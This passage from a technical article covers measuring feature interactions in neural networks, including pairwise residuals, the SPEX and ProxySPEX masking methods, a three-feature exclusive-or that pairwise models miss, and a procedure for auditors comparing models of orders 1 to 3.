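| Llama-3.1 8B | Name | 20.0% | 54% | 25.6% | 78% |
| | Fact | 28.2% | 48% | 9.2% | 79% |
| | Recipient | 21.5% | 53% | 17.7% | 78% |
| | Numbers | 32.3% | 66% | 21.5% | 78% |

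In late layers, pairs recover most of what single features miss. In early layers they often recover only about half, probably in part because more layers follow and can combine the features further.

The share recovered by pairs is misleading without SAR₁, the fraction of variance that single features leave unexplained. At layer 22 of Gemma, pairs recovered only 28% of this remainder for number comparison, but the remainder was just 2.1% of the variance. In the late layer of Llama, pairs recovered 78% of the remainder for names, but roughly 6% of the variance was still unexplained.

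These figures are also imprecise. A model with 16 features and all their pairs has 137 coefficients, and 256 results are few for estimating that many. Errors in the coefficients count as unexplained variance, which makes pairs look worse than they are. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of fitted subsets from 224 to 256, the residual after pairs changed by about 21%. The finding that pairs help is more reliable. Adding pairs improved the ranking of new subsets in all 18 combinations of model and task, and pairs did better than an equal number of randomly chosen triples.

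The residual also depends on the choice of features, so the amount of interaction in a network is defined only relative to a given set of them. The team mixed the 16 contributions into 16 others that span the same space and have the same sum. With these mixtures as features, SAR₁ was higher in all 18 cases. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, it rose from 2.2% to 12.0%.

Adding features can produce much stronger interactions than removing them. In a second experiment, the team took 16 published directions for steering Llama, each at a different layer, and added 1,024 combinations of them while the model answered 1,400 exam questions. Single directions left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and including pairs reduced that to 39%. Using pairs made predictions for new combinations worse in five of the 14 subjects, including law and physics. This is probably due more to noise than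 to an absence of interactions, since each subject had only 100 questions.

### Masking the input and searching every order

The same approach works on the input of a language model, with words or sentences as features. But a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million triples, far too many to fit one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for a few important groups without listing every candidate.

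The method replaces some of the words with a placeholder, runs the model and records its output. It then describes the output as a sum of *parity terms*. Each term has a group of words and a number F. It adds F to the sum if an even number of the group's words remain in the text, and −F if an odd number remain.

The method runs the masked texts in batches, arranged so that each of a few hundred totals is the sum of many groups' terms. Few groups matter, so most totals contain at most one large term. Shifting the masks flips the sign of that term in a pattern that depends on which words are in its group. An algorithm designed to correct transmission errors then recovers the words from the signs. The experiments' settings favour groups of up to about five words.

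To score the result, Kang and colleagues predict the model's output for 10,000 new random masks and compute its *faithfulness*:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared deviation of the outputs from their average)

A faithfulness of 0.9 means that 10% of the variance remains unexplained, so this is one minus a residual like SAR. The table compares SPEX with models fitted to all groups up to a given size. Empty cells are cases where the number of groups made the fit impractical:

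| Input | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to four | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | | | | 0.71 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | | 0.58 |
| Questions about several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
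| Questions about several articles, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | | | 0.57 |

For the sentiment of short reviews, pairs leave only 4% of the variance. For questions about several articles, they leave 37%, and triples still leave 23%. This makes sense, because answering these questions can require combining up to three sentences. Whether a list of pairs is good enough therefore depends heavily on the task. (The models were small: DistilBERT for the reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the questions.)

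In one example with 128 sentences, the most important triple that SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. In another, GPT-4o mini was wrong 92% of the time on a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley was heading *away* from the people on the track. SPEX found a group of four words, both occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, which is plausible but hard to establish from one prompt.

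The main computational demand is the number of model runs. To explain a single input at the setting used for the table, SPEX needs 16,128 runs for 8 to 11 features, 31,488 for about 100, and 43,008 for 1,000 to 2,000.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs about tenfold for the same faithfulness. The method trains boosted decision trees to imitate the model on randomly masked inputs, converts the trees exactly into parity terms, and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough in tests on film reviews and image captions. With 100 features, the experiments used roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs.

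Trees work well here because important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. For each of the largest terms, Butler and colleagues removed one feature at a time and checked whether the smaller group was also among the largest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. This evidence comes from terms that SPEX had found in 20 reviews and 20 captions. When they tested boosted trees on made-up functions with important groups of five features and no smaller ones, the trees did poorly.

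### Three features that leave no trace in pairs

The exclusive-or of three features is a small example of such a function. Suppose the outcome is 1 if an odd number of the three are present, and 0 otherwise. In 0/1 coding, this is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

If the features are independent coin flips, no pair of them helps predict the outcome. The third feature is present half of the time whatever the values of the first two, so the outcome averages 0.5 in all four cells of their table. FAST would have nothing to fit in that table, and H² would show no interaction. The best pairwise model always predicts 0.5, so SAR₁ and SAR₂ are both 100%, and more data won't change this.

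The formula contains three pair weights of −2, but the second difference of two features is −2 when the third is absent and +2 when it is present, so it averages zero. Squaring the second differences before averaging them gives 4, which reveals an interaction. SPEX can also find the three-feature group, since the function is a constant plus one parity term. Boosted trees have trouble finding it because no first split reduces the error.

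The cancellation requires each feature to be present in half of the texts. If each is instead present in a share q of the texts, independently of the others, the average second difference is −2 + 4q. For words that occur in 1% of texts, this is −1.96, so the triple looks like three ordinary pairs.

Correlation can disguise the triple even better. Suppose the third word occurs only in texts that contain the first, as "Francisco" seldom occurs without "San". Then x₁x₃ is the same as x₃, and x₁x₂x₃ is the same as x₂x₃, so the formula becomes

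x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃

This pairwise model is correct for every text in the data, and testing it on more texts from the same source would never reveal an error. But for a text that contains only the third word, the model predicts −1 when the true outcome is 1.

### Comparing orders 1, 2 and 3

An auditor can check for missing triples by fitting models of all three orders and comparing their errors:

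1. To check a description of a network, switch the chosen features on and off independently, each with probability ½, and record the network's score. To check a pairwise model against the world, use labelled examples.
2. Set aside part of the results. Fit models with terms for single features, for groups of up to two and for groups of up to three, using the same method for each. Choose the penalty separately for each order by cross-validation.
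3. Compute each model's squared error on the results that were set aside, and divide it by their variance. For labels with two classes, compare the log loss instead.
4. Repeat this with several random splits to see how much the differences vary.

For the functions in this section, with enough data, the unexplained shares would be:

| Function | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 23.6% | 0% | 0% |
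| Toy model plus 1.2 for all three words | 24.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Exclusive-or of three coin flips | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, but the third feature occurs only with the first, in half of those texts | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is why the auditor should switch features independently whenever possible. Doing so produces the combinations missing from the data, and the same function then gives the result in the third row. With labelled examples alone, the auditor can only list the missing combinations and say that the check doesn't cover them.

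If the error rises from order 2 to order 3, there are probably too few results to fit the triples, and the triples may still have an effect. A model of 16 features has 17 coefficients at order 1, 137 at order 2 and 697 at order 3, so the 256 results that Ma and colleagues fitted for each prompt would be too few for an ordinary fit with triples. With more than a few dozen features, the auditor has to test a shortlist of triples or use a method like SPEX.

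If the error stays high at order 3, groups of more than three features may be responsible. A network that always gives the same output for the same input has no noise, so with enough runs any remaining error must come from these larger groups. Labelled data contain noise, so the auditor needs an unrestricted model, such as boosted trees, to estimate how much of the error is avoidable.

The auditor should also compute errors separately for inputs that contain all three features of a suspected triple, as when correcting a pair. Three rare words hardly ever occur together in natural data, so the auditor may have to write texts that contain them. To check a model against the world, the auditor may also need people to label those texts.
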